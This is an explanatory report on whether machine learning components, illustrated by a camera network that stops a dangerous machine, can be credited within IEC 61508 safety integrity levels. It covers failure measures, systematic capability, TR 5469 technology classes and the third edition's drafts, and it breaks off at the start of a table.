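# Whether machine learning components can be credited within functional safety integrity levels

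## Safety functions, integrity levels and what it means to credit a component

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with systems that act when something goes wrong. For example, a sensor detects a dangerous condition, a controller processes the signal, and a valve closes or a motor stops. The general standard is IEC 61508, first published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) in 1998. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable equipment in any industry. Process plants, railways, machinery and cars also have sector standards, many of them derived from IEC 61508. IEC 61508 assigns each protective function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. The level limits how often the function may fail dangerously and determines how rigorously people must specify, build and check it.

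Engineers wrote these rules for equipment whose behaviour was specified in advance, so the rules are hard to apply to a component that learned its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that recognises people in camera images. The question is whether a designer may credit such a component, which means counting its contribution when showing that a function reaches its SIL. The alternative is to keep the component advisory and show that conventional equipment reaches the SIL without it.

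Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts that in the 1980s many engineers questioned whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems at all. They understood hardwired relays, but software looked opaque to them, and its faults could stay hidden for long periods until a particular operating condition triggered them. IEC 61508 came out of the industry's effort to settle the matter, and software was accepted under conditions that are important for learned components.

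### From a hazard to a level

The work starts with a hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a common method, people who know the plant go through its drawings section by section. They combine a quantity such as pressure or flow with a guideword such as "more", "no" or "reverse", and ask what could cause that deviation and where it would lead. For instance, "more pressure" in a separator tank might come from an outlet valve that closes by mistake, and might burst the tank. The team estimates how often each such event would occur and how bad it would be. If the risk exceeds what the owner or the authorities tolerate, safeguards must reduce it to that level.

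A safety function is an action that puts or keeps equipment in a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. In Lundteigen's tank example, the outlet valve closes in error once a year, and the required risk reduction is a factor of 1,000, so the hazardous event may occur only once in 1,000 years. A mechanical relief valve provides a factor of 10. An instrumented function, in which a pressure transmitter, a controller and an inlet valve shut off the inflow, must provide the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail no more than once in 100 demands. This is exactly on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses SIL 2, the stricter level. The relief valve receives no SIL because it has no electronics.

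A SIL reflects how much somebody has decided to rely on a particular function to reduce a particular risk. If the relief valve is credited with less of the risk reduction, the same transmitter and controller need a higher level.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor, 1/PFD | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | above 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
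| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | above 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | above 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | above 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

PFD is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when a demand occurs. It applies in low-demand mode, where demands come at most once a year, as with the tank. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. It applies in high-demand mode, where demands come more often, and in continuous mode, where the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, but railway signalling relies on it because few other safeguards are available.

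The choice of column can change the SIL a function needs. For a low-demand function, the rate of hazardous events equals the demand rate multiplied by the PFD, so more frequent demands require a lower PFD to keep that rate the same. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a flare system, which burns off excess gas. At 2 demands a year, its safety function needs a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. At 20 demands a year, it needs 0.0005, which is SIL 3. The tolerated failure frequency in both cases is one in a hundred years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is SIL 1 in the PFH column at any demand rate. The process-industry standard, IEC 61511, permits either measure for high-demand functions and has no guidance on choosing between them.

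### Failure rates, systematic capability and architecture

Once a function has a required SIL, the designer must show a low enough calculated rate of random hardware failure, enough systematic capability, and an architecture that tolerates enough faults. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing another.

A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation. A contact wears, or a valve sticks. Nobody can predict when a given valve will stick, but a large population of valves sticks at a fairly steady rate, and an engineer can combine the rates of the parts into a figure for the whole function. For one sensor, one logic unit and one valve in a row, Lundteigen and colleagues use the approximation

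PFD ≈ (λ_sensor + λ_logic + λ_valve) × τ / 2

where each λ is the device's rate of dangerous failures that its own diagnostics miss, and τ is the interval between proof tests, in which staff exercise the function to find hidden faults. (The division by two is there because a hidden fault has, on average, been sitting there for half the interval.) Their illustrative rates are 10⁻⁶ per hour for the sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the valve. With a test once a year the formula gives about 0.018, a SIL 1 figure. A test every 2,439 hours, or 3.6 times a year, brings it down to 0.005 and into SIL 2. The valve contributes nearly three quarters of the total, which is worth remembering when the discussion turns to clever sensors. For PFH the test interval drops out, and the three rates simply add up to 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

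A systematic failure has a definite cause in specification, design, manufacture or use, and can be eliminated only by changing that cause. Examples include a wrong trip setting and a level sensor on a badly placed nozzle. Every software fault is also systematic, because software does not wear out. If a faulty program is copied onto a thousand controllers, all thousand will fail on the input that reaches the fault. Because the copies do not age at different speeds, engineers cannot count their failures the way they count stuck valves. In *Systematic Capability for Elements*, a talk for an industry body called the 61508 Association, Reeve (2014) argues that engineers cannot easily predict the events that lead to systematic failures and therefore cannot quantify the failures.

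This is why conventional software has no failure rate under IEC 61508. One can object that the inputs that trigger a fault occur at some frequency, so the failures do too, and this objection is stronger for learned components. Random and systematic failures are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. Lundteigen describes PFD and PFH figures as covering systematic failures "to a certain extent", presumably because field records mix the two kinds. But the standard guards against software faults mainly by prescribing development methods rather than by measuring failure rates.

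Systematic capability, graded SC 1 to SC 4, measures that defence. It expresses the confidence that an element's systematic integrity meets the requirements of the SIL with the same number, provided the element is used as its safety manual instructs. Reeve lists three routes to it. A manufacturer can follow the full development lifecycle with the prescribed techniques or justify the element as proven in use. The third route is for software that existed before the project began.

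The prescribed techniques are listed in tables and graded by SIL. A strongly typed programming language, for example, is highly recommended at every level, so a developer who doesn't use one must explain why. Automatic checking of the error-prone parts of a language is highly recommended only at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Using field experience to catch faults when validating a complete system is recommended up to SIL 3 but "not recommended" at SIL 4. An independent assessor then examines the evidence, and Reeve acknowledges that some of the judgements are qualitative.

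The remaining part is architecture, a prescribed minimum number of spare channels that applies even if the calculated PFD is good enough. According to Lundteigen, the industry wanted "brake pads" on its trust in the calculation, since optimistic failure rates produce an optimistic PFD. The key quantity is hardware fault tolerance, the number of dangerous faults that a subsystem can suffer and still work. A subsystem with three sensors tolerates one fault if it needs two votes to act, and two faults if any single vote is enough.

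The fault tolerance a given SIL requires depends on the device. On the usual route, designers consider the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that either lead to the safe state or are detected by diagnostics. They also separate simple devices with well-known failure modes (type A) from the rest (type B), which usually include anything with a processor. A single type B device with a safe failure fraction between 60 and 90 per cent supports SIL 1. Such devices support SIL 2 with a fault tolerance of one and SIL 3 with a fault tolerance of two.

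A sample data sheet in Reeve's talk shows how the three requirements interact. The position sensor it describes has SC 2 and a PFD of 0.0094, which both suggest SIL 2. But the sensor is type B with a safe failure fraction of 74 per cent, so a designer who uses one alone can claim only SIL 1. Its PFD also leaves little room for a controller or a valve, because the SIL 2 limit of 0.01 applies to the entire function and the sensor accounts for 94 per cent of it. Adding a second sensor, with either one able to trigger the action, raises the architectural limit to SIL 2 and lowers the PFD.

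Redundancy protects less against systematic failure. Reeve explains the rule that limits a combination of elements to one level above the lowest systematic capability among them, however many elements it contains, and allows that increase only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

### Why there is no such thing as a SIL 2 sensor

Omron's *What Is A Safety Integrity Level (SIL)?* reproduces the IEC's explanation that a SIL applies to a safety function, not to a system or any part of one. Salespeople still speak of "SIL 2 sensors", and the shorthand causes trouble. According to another IEC extract, in Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, such a label can legitimately mean the highest SIL that anyone may claim for a function that uses the component. An element contributes a systematic capability and, if it is hardware, failure data, but the function's SIL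 depends on the complete chain, including its architecture, its test intervals and how people use it.

The draft third edition of the standard's first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps to this. Under its scope, a manufacturer can apply the document to part of a safety function but gets no final SIL statement for that part. Under a note in the scope, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs an AI algorithm, whatever the algorithm's technology class (a grading of how far safety methods can deal with it). A certificate for the computer therefore does not cover the neural network running on it.

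According to IEC (2026), the third edition clarifies the difference between a required SIL and an achieved systematic capability, among other points. Voting closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until it appears, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

### A camera that stops a machine

A neural network is a large calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on example images for which the right answer is known and adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the errors. During inference, which comes after training, the network computes an answer for a new image. A learned component is any software element whose parameters were set by training. Nobody writes a description of what a person looks like for the network to follow. The Bureau of Indian Standards'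 *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes such functions as driven less by specification than by observation of data, so that a model comes out wrong where its training data left out an important case.

The component's error rate therefore depends on its operating conditions, meaning the situations it meets and how often it meets each one. If the factory buys new overalls or moves the machine next to a window, the error rate may well change even though the network has not, because the rate applies only to a particular mix of images. Conventional sensors have limits too. The data sheet for Reeve's position sensor gives an operating range of −20 to +70 °C, but an equivalent specification for "people as they may appear in front of this camera" is much harder to write.

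From here on, this report uses the example of a machine that can injure anyone who enters its working area while it moves. The safety function is to stop the machine when a person enters. A camera takes images of the area, and a computer runs a neural network that classifies each image as "person" or "no person". A safety controller reads this output and opens the contactors that feed the motor if the output is "person" or the signal is lost. The camera, computer and network together act as the sensor, doing the job that a light curtain would otherwise do. The safety controller is the logic and the contactors are the actuator, and both are conventional.

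People walk into such areas many times a week, so the PFH column applies. If the risk assessment calls for SIL 2, the whole chain must average fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous running, or 114 years.

Some failures in this chain, such as a contactor welding shut or a memory chip dying, are familiar and have failure rates. But suppose a worker crouches in a coat the colour of the floor and the network outputs "no person". No part has broken. The same image would produce the same miss tomorrow and on every other copy of the product, and fixing it means changing the model or its training data. The standard defines this as a systematic failure, so the network has no obvious λ to add to the sum. It would need systematic capability instead, and the routes to it are development methods designed for hand-written programs or a record of use.

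### Credited and advisory

Crediting a safeguard means multiplying by a number below 1 when estimating how often a hazardous event occurs, while a safeguard without credit enters the calculation as exactly 1. In the tank example, one valve closure a year times 1/100 for the instrumented function times 1/10 for the relief valve gives one hazardous event in 1,000 years. Lundteigen describes this convention for the ordinary control system in an analysis of protection layers, where an analyst may enter 0.1 at best and enters 1 when giving the system no credit. An uncredited system may still prevent most upsets in practice, but the calculation leaves out that benefit.

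An advisory function informs people or other systems, and nobody claims any risk reduction for it. The camera could be advisory or credited. Suppose a conventional laser scanner stops the machine and meets SIL 2 on its own, while the network sounds a warning when it detects someone walking towards the area. The network is then advisory, and the SIL 2 claim for the scanner stands even if the network misses everybody. If the scanner is removed and the network's output triggers the stop instead, the network is credited. Every missed person is then a dangerous failure of the safety function, and someone has to show that such misses are rare enough.

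An advisory model can still make a system less safe. The Bureau of Indian Standards text has a separate category for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, such as a technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. In the tank example, a model that advises operators how to run the process more profitably might cause the outlet valve to close in error twice a year instead of once. The hazardous event would then occur once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000, even though no safeguard had become less reliable, and the instrumented function would now be in high-demand mode. A designer who calls a model advisory still has to check that the safety claim holds when the model gives bad advice, as well as when it gives none.

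## What IEC 61508 allows

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains very little about artificial intelligence. Part 3 covers software, and its Table A.2 grades techniques for designing a software architecture. The table gives no recommendation for "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Clause C.3.9 of Part 7, a catalogue of techniques, explains this entry. Engineers can read these passages in two ways, and a designer who wants to credit the camera network at SIL 2 has to decide which reading to defend.

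### Two readings of one row

Some engineers take the row to cover every use of AI in a safety system. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog article from around 2018 by the chip maker Analog Devices, says that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and that there is no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. According to the article, one of the main objections is that AI is too complex for a discipline that values simplicity. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI.

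The narrower reading starts from the words "fault correction". Clause C.3.9 sits among techniques that help a running program survive faults, such as retrying a failed operation, degrading gracefully and reconfiguring the system. The AI it describes forecasts faults from trends, corrects them and supports maintenance, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. That sounds like a rule-based expert system of the 1980s or 1990s. The description is also fairly favourable. Analog Devices quotes a passage according to which AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system" (diverse channels do the same job with different designs). Dynamic reconfiguration, the next row of Table A.2, has the same grades, so the committee was probably worried about software that changes its behaviour after testing. On this reading,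 the row does not apply to the camera network, because the network corrects no faults and does not change after training.

The wording of the clause favours the narrow reading, but on that reading the standard does not discuss learned safety functions, so it has not approved them. Lundteigen's objections come from another table in Part 3, which lists properties that safety software should have, including a correct specification, simplicity and predictable behaviour. She argues that a trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and that reviewers cannot check its code as they would check a conventional program. These objections hold on either reading of Table A.2, and also at SIL 1, where the row contains no advice against AI.

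### What "not recommended" requires of a developer

Lundteigen defines "not recommended" as strong advice against a technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. "Does not permit" is therefore too strong a description of the grade itself. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended* adds that the developer should set out the rationale during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. This means making the case for the network before building the system.

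Omron also points out that Part 2 of the standard, which covers hardware and complete systems, requires a written rationale for using a technique that is not recommended, while the software tables of Part 3 only recommend giving a rationale. But a separate clause on software architecture requires developers to justify their choice of techniques, even if they follow every recommendation.

For the camera at SIL 2, the two readings therefore lead to similar paperwork. On the broad reading, the developer explains why a network should do this job despite the advice against it, and seeks the assessor's agreement. The developer must still justify the architecture on the narrow reading, even though the standard does not advise against the network. The practical difference is that an assessor who takes the broad view can start with a presumption against the network, and the standard does not oblige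 that assessor to accept the rationale.

A developer also cannot settle whether a machine learning component can be credited by following enough of the other rows in the software tables. Omron stresses that the tables are not checklists, and that no formula for combining techniques guarantees success in a given application.

### Technology classes and usage levels

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, offers a more useful way to sort the cases, grading the AI technology and its use separately. As a technical report, it provides information rather than requirements, and it presents this scheme only as an example. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition starts from the premise that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

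There are three technology classes:

- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of what is needed, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and no known additional methods fill the gap.

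Class II is unrelated to SIL 2 or systematic capability SC 2. A higher class is worse, unlike a higher SIL, which is more demanding.

These definitions describe the state of engineering knowledge as much as the technology. A class III technology could move to class II if somebody found a suitable way to verify it. Class II also depends on the "necessary" risk reduction, which differs between functions, so it seems that the same network could be class II in a SIL 1 function and class III in a SIL 3 function if the available evidence supported only the risk reduction required for SIL 1.

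Learning from data does not by itself rule out class I. The report's introduction distinguishes models that rest on a known scientific relationship from models of phenomena that nobody can describe so exactly. For example, if an engineer uses measurements to fit two coefficients in a well-understood equation for flow through a valve, the fitted equation is a learned component in the sense used here, but a reviewer can compare it with the physics. A reviewer could not check a model that recognizes people in camera images this way, because no equation describes how people look to a camera.

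The usage level depends on how directly the technology affects a safety function. The examples below are variations on the machine with the camera.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The network detects a person and the controller stops the machine |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network checks a conventional scanner for signs of a fault |
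| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A learning tool produces the rules that the controller later applies |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions by the function | A tool sorts recorded images so that engineers can choose test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A network sounds a warning before anyone reaches the scanner's stopping zone |
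| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network on a separate computer counts passers-by for production statistics |

The boundary between B1 and B2 is hard to apply because the definitions leave open how much a tool must shape the finished function. The examples in the table are one plausible interpretation. At level A2, the diagnostic is critical to the safety claim if the scanner reaches its required safe failure fraction only because the network detects its faults. A note in the report allows the evaluation to change with the importance of the diagnostic.

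The scheme's table assigns one of three outcomes to each of the eighteen combinations of class and level. At levels A1 to C, developers can apply existing standards to class I technology. For class II they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which adds measures to the existing concepts. For class III, no adequate set was known when the report appeared. At level D the existing concepts are enough for all three classes, because the technology is isolated from the safety function.

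The entry for class II doesn't list the requirements, so developers have to assemble them from existing standards and from the report's chapters on risk factors, verification, architecture and development processes. These chapters include a mapping of conventional software techniques and designs with monitors or back-ups. The factors to consider include the degree of automation, the transparency of the model's decisions and the complexity of its surroundings. Two competent developers could therefore choose different requirements for similar cameras.

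The entry for class III at level C affects advisory models such as the warning network in the table. The network carries no safety claim, but workers might rely on its warnings and approach the machine less carefully, which would place more demands on the scanner. That indirect effect puts the network at level C. If it is also class III, the scheme offers no known set of requirements for it. The designer would have to remove the indirect effect, so that the network qualifies for level D, or find methods that justify class II.

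### Learning has to stop before use

At levels A1 to C, the scheme allows only offline learning, which takes place during development. A model may continue to learn while in use only at level D. The restriction exists because verification and validation apply to the model that the engineers tested, and if its parameters change every night, its behaviour gradually moves away from what they examined.

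A developer can still improve the camera network by collecting new images from the factory, training a new version elsewhere, testing it and releasing it as a modification. The machine itself may not adjust the network in response to changes in the images. The same limit applies to the warning network at level C, even though nobody claims any risk reduction for it. It would also apply to a plant-optimisation model that keeps learning from live data and can change the demand rate on a safety function.

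### Classifying the camera

When the network's output triggers the stop, the usage level is A1. The technology class is harder to determine because a component's elements may belong to different classes. For machine learning, the report lists elements such as the frameworks used to build a model, the format that describes it and the compilers that turn it into machine code. Its example of class I is the set of C++ libraries that carry out a neural network's calculations.

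A routine that multiplies two arrays of numbers can be built and reviewed as ordinary safety software. An engineer can specify the correct result for any valid input and what should happen if the arrays have the wrong sizes. A reviewer can read the code, and a tester can compare its results with an independent calculation. Rounding and timing need attention, but the existing rules for software cover both.

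The trained model consists of the numbers that the routine multiplies. A library can do this arithmetic perfectly and the model can still output "no person" for a worker crouching in a coat the colour of the floor. Reviewing the library more thoroughly would not reveal that miss. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or class III, even where the libraries they run on are class I.

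Whether this model belongs in class II depends on what the developer can show. If the camera is fixed indoors, with controlled lighting and a short list of permitted clothing, the developer has a reasonable chance of describing the operating conditions and testing against them. Both tasks are much harder if the camera is in an outdoor yard open to the public, and class III becomes more plausible. The same network architecture could be used in both places, so the class depends on the model's use and the methods applied to it, and a supplier cannot settle it by labelling the product.

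### What changes in the third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts the idea of classes. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4, which contains the standard's definitions, adds them as "software technology classes" to cover AI. Notes in the other parts refer readers to TR 5469 for details.

The scope of IEC's draft of Part 1 covers class I algorithms without further conditions, and class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification that builds on TR 5469. The provision does not mention class III, which appears only in the note on hardware described earlier. That note gives a designer no basis for crediting a class III model.

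By contrast, the scope of the draft of Part 3 covers class I and then classes II and III together, without making TS 22440 a condition. Notes on BSI's comment page for the same draft refer readers to TR 5469 and TS 22440 "for further details" but do not require them. Read literally, the software part applies to algorithms that the general part leaves out.

This may be a drafting error. The two drafts, which went out for voting a week apart in February 2025, also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, so they were not fully aligned. Alternatively, "applies" in Part 3 may mean only that the developer must follow the software rules, whether or not that is possible. A class III model in a safety function would then fail the rules, because by definition no known methods achieve the required properties. Under either explanation, the wording of Part 3 is a poor basis for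 crediting a class III model.

Part 1's scope makes TS 22440 a source of additional requirements for class II, but the draft's list of normative references (documents whose content can form part of the requirements) omits it. The committee may have corrected this in the final text. If not, developers and assessors could disagree about how binding TS 22440 is.

The third edition seems likely to drop the old row advising against AI for fault correction. In IEC's draft of Part 7, the heading for clause C.3.9 is "Not Used", the committee's phrase for deleted techniques. According to its foreword, the draft of Part 3 mentions AI only in its scope, which refers to external guidance. This suggests that the row in Table A.2 has gone as well. If so, the argument over the row's meaning will end with the 2010 edition. But the third edition has no method of its own for assessing AI and leaves that to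 TS 22440.

IEC had not published the third edition by mid-November 2026. Voting on Part 2 closed on 13 November, the same day as Part 1, according to its catalogue entry. The final text of Part 3 reached the formal approval stage on 1 June, according to the Albanian General Directorate of Standardization. The official summary of the final Part 1 still mentions a clarification of AI through software technology classes, but omits the wording of the scope. Only the published texts of Parts 1, 3 and 4 will show whether the committee resolved the difference over class III. Until then, a developer can use TR 5469 to support an argument for a network under the 2010 edition.

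### The unfinished specification

TS 22440 has three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. Unlike a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements, but it does not have the full standing of an International Standard.

The German standards body DIN has published the planned scope of Part 1, which follows the three uses of AI in TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, AI controlling equipment while a conventional safety function protects people from it, and AI used to design and verify a safety function. Developers are to apply the specification together with the relevant functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. The second use matters to designers who do not want to credit a model, because the safety claim rests on the conventional protection.

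The proposal for Part 2, which BSI published for comment, covers all types of AI and gives specific details on machine learning. It also discusses, in general terms, how security threats can affect safety. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series. The functional safety members come from the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, which should help keep the series consistent with that standard.

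According to their catalogue entries, ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* as projects on 6 May 2024. Neither entry records publication. Part 3 had reached the committee draft stage by 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft still has to go through revision and approval, so the third edition of IEC 61508 could appear before the complete series that it relies on for class II.

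### What class II status gives a designer

The draft of Part 1 would bring a class II learned component within the scope of IEC 61508, provided that the developer also meets the requirements of TS 22440. A designer could then include the camera network in a function with a claimed SIL, and an assessor would have requirements to check instead of the disputed table row in the 2010 edition.

The draft's introduction allows developers who have met all the requirements to claim that a safety function achieves its target failure measure, even though they generally cannot quantify its systematic failures. This rule already applies to conventional software. If it also extends to class II, compliance with IEC 61508 and TS 22440 could support a SIL claim without a separate failure rate for the model.

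That extension warrants caution. The committee based the existing requirements on practical experience in industry, and nobody has comparable experience with an unfinished specification. A network's errors are also easier to count than the hidden faults of a conventional program. If one person enters the machine's working area every hour and tests show that the network misses one entry in 10,000, the expected rate is 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 2. A developer could hardly use complete development records to dismiss that figure.

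Class II status does not give the model a SIL, a systematic capability or a failure rate. The developer still has to choose the additional requirements, produce the evidence and persuade an assessor that both are sufficient for the level claimed. The status also does not transfer automatically to another site, because the additional methods may work less well there. If the factory introduces new overalls and the developer retrains the network to recognise them, the assessor has to consider the modified model, and the evidence for the old one may no longer be enough.

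## Whether training can meet the requirements on software development

Assessors accept ordinary software in a safety function mainly because of how people developed it. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarise the reasoning as the principle that enough rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. They were writing about ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, which grades rigour from ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D, but systematic capability in IEC 61508 rests on the same idea. The reasoning in aviation is similar. According to the software standard DO-178C, as quoted in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as engineers do for random hardware failures. These standards prescribe development work instead, and much of that work assumes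 that a person wrote the program.

### How ordinary software earns systematic capability

The safety controller in the camera example runs a conventional program. Its specification might require the contactors to open within 50 milliseconds if the camera's signal is "person" or is missing. Designers divide the program into modules and record which requirement each module implements, a practice called traceability. Programmers follow rules that keep the code readable, and a colleague checks the code against the design.

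Testers then derive test cases from the specification and measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements or branches that the tests executed. A branch that no test reached may contain a fault or serve no requirement. If somebody later changes the time limit, the team uses the traceability records to find the affected modules and tests, and repeats those checks.

These activities matter because they give the software properties such as the predictable behaviour that Lundteigen finds lacking in trained systems. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists freedom from design faults and a design that people can verify and test as two more properties from IEC 61508-3 that AI may make harder to achieve. A developer who drops an activity because it doesn't suit a network should therefore show that something else provides the same property.

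### Specifying a person

The contactor program's specification covers every input the program can receive, but nobody can write an equivalent for the network. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be, and cite research suggesting that rules can only partly define such categories and that examples are needed as well. A worker may crouch, use a wheelchair or carry a panel that hides most of her body. If engineers could write a complete rule for recognising people in all such cases, they could program it and would have little need for a network.

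A training set is a poor substitute for a rule. A rule such as "Open the contactors if the signal is missing" covers an unlimited number of situations, whereas 100,000 images cover only the situations they show, and the dangerous ones are often rare. Training also doesn't verify the network, because it fits the network to the training images. A good score on those images is therefore close to guaranteed and is weak evidence of how the network will perform on others.

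Engineers can still specify parts of the task. Salay and colleagues give the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which developers can build into training or check on the finished model. That rule removes false detections, but it would not prevent the camera's dangerous failure, which is missing a person. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cites a more useful approach in IEC 61496 and IEC TS 62998-1, two documents on protective sensors. They break person detection down into functions that testers can check regardless of the software used, such as whether a certain number of pixels return a value within a tolerance. For the camera, such a requirement might be to output "person" whenever at least 2,000 pixels of a human body are visible.

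The rest of the specification becomes requirements on data. In the technical report's example of a car camera, the team specifies how many images it needs, which roads and weather they must include, and how to divide them between training and testing. It also requires two people to mark the lane boundaries in every image independently, and a third to repeat the work on a random 10 per cent. The factory team could label the outlines of workers in the same way. Disagreements between annotators would show which images are ambiguous, and might show that the definition of "person" needs to be clearer about somebody half hidden behind a machine.

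### Tracing and reviewing what the network learned

A developer can trace the requirement to detect crouching people to a line in the data requirements, then to the images and to the test results on similar images. The developer cannot trace it into the model, because no particular group of parameters corresponds to crouching. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, note that this makes it hard to find the root cause of a wrong output. If the network misses a crouching worker, the developers can add images of crouching workers, retrain and see whether that helped, whereas a programmer whose code opens the contactors too late can look for the faulty line.

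Reviewers face the same obstacle, because they can inspect the training scripts, the choice of images and the labels, but the parameters are a long list of numbers with no readable logic. Salay and Czarnecki regard this as a real loss even when there is no specification, since any reviewer knows what people look like and would recognise bad logic in a person detector if they could read it.

Explanation software helps a little with checking a model's internals. LIME, for instance, estimates which parts of an input led to a particular output. Morikawa and Matsubara rate it as a partial aid because there are far too many situations to explain one by one. None of the four explanation techniques they examined fully supported specification, consistency checks or internal verification.

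### Coverage without branches

Testers can measure structural coverage for a network, but the figure means little. A typical image network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single test image may execute every statement. A team could report 100 per cent coverage without having tested the network on any image of a crouching worker.

Developers measure coverage of the operating conditions instead. If they list six kinds of clothing, five postures, four lighting conditions and ten positions, there are 1,200 combinations, and 30 images of each would make a test set of 36,000. But the list may be incomplete. If nobody thought to include the new overalls, the test set can cover every combination and still contain no image of them.

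Robustness tests check whether the output changes when testers alter each image slightly, for example by dimming the light, blurring the picture or putting dirt on the lens. Some older techniques also carry over. Salay and colleagues include fault injection because testers can break connections in a network or alter its parameters at random. Statistical testing addresses how many errors the tests may reveal before the model fails them.

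### Controlled change

After a small change to a conventional program, a team often needs to repeat only some of its checks, but retraining a network can alter every parameter. Salay and colleagues add that training may produce a different model even from the same images, because the procedure can reach any of several solutions. A network retrained on the new overalls might therefore start to miss people in the old ones. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that a team must revalidate the complete system after any retraining.

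Configuration management still applies but has to cover more. The team has to keep the images, labels, training settings and parameters of every release so that others can reconstruct what it tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards text also recommends planning for change during development, with a protocol that states which events lead to a new model and how the team responds. A computer can repeat 36,000 image tests with little effort, but repeating trials with people and a real machine takes a lot of work, which may discourage a factory from correcting a model that needs it.

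Morikawa and Matsubara also raise the deeper difficulty that a model's outputs can be wrong even if the team's design and implementation process was entirely reliable. Careful teams release faulty programs too, but a fault in a program is a departure from its specification that better work could have prevented. Developers expect a trained network to keep some error rate even when every step has gone as planned. A complete development record is therefore weaker evidence for a network than for a program.

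### How much of ISO 26262 survived

Of the 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, 34 applied to individual software units. In 2017, Salay and colleagues sorted these 34 into techniques that work unchanged for machine learning, techniques that need adapting and techniques that do not apply. About 40 per cent did not apply. The techniques that worked unchanged and were graded "highly recommended" were mostly relevant to the lower ASILs.

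That 40 per cent is a weak guide to how much evidence is lost. One of the excluded techniques is a rule against using the same variable name twice, which has no counterpart in a network and whose loss matters little. The researchers proposed writing such requirements in terms of their purpose, in this case making the implementation clearer to reviewers, so that developers using other technologies could find their own way to meet them.

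Salay and Czarnecki's 2018 analysis is more informative because it separates the two causes. For 83 methods, they asked which verification and testing methods remain usable if there is no specification, and which remain if nobody can interpret the implementation. They calculated a score for each ASIL and averaged the four results:

S = Σ C(m) × R(m) / Σ R(m)

C(m) is 1 if method m remains usable and 0 otherwise. R(m) is 1 if the method is recommended and 2 if it is highly recommended.

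| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The camera network has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and the researchers did not score that combination. A method usable with both problems must be usable with each alone, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods could remain. These figures are now historical, since ISO/PAS 8800 gives road-vehicle developers a separate life cycle for AI, but they help to explain why later guidance concentrates on data and testing.

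### TR 5469, row by row and stage by stage

Annex A of TR 5469 does a similar exercise for IEC 61508-3, without counting, by commenting on each row of the standard's technique tables. The comments often distinguish the model from elements that are the same in every application, such as a library of C++ routines.

| Technique | C++ library | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
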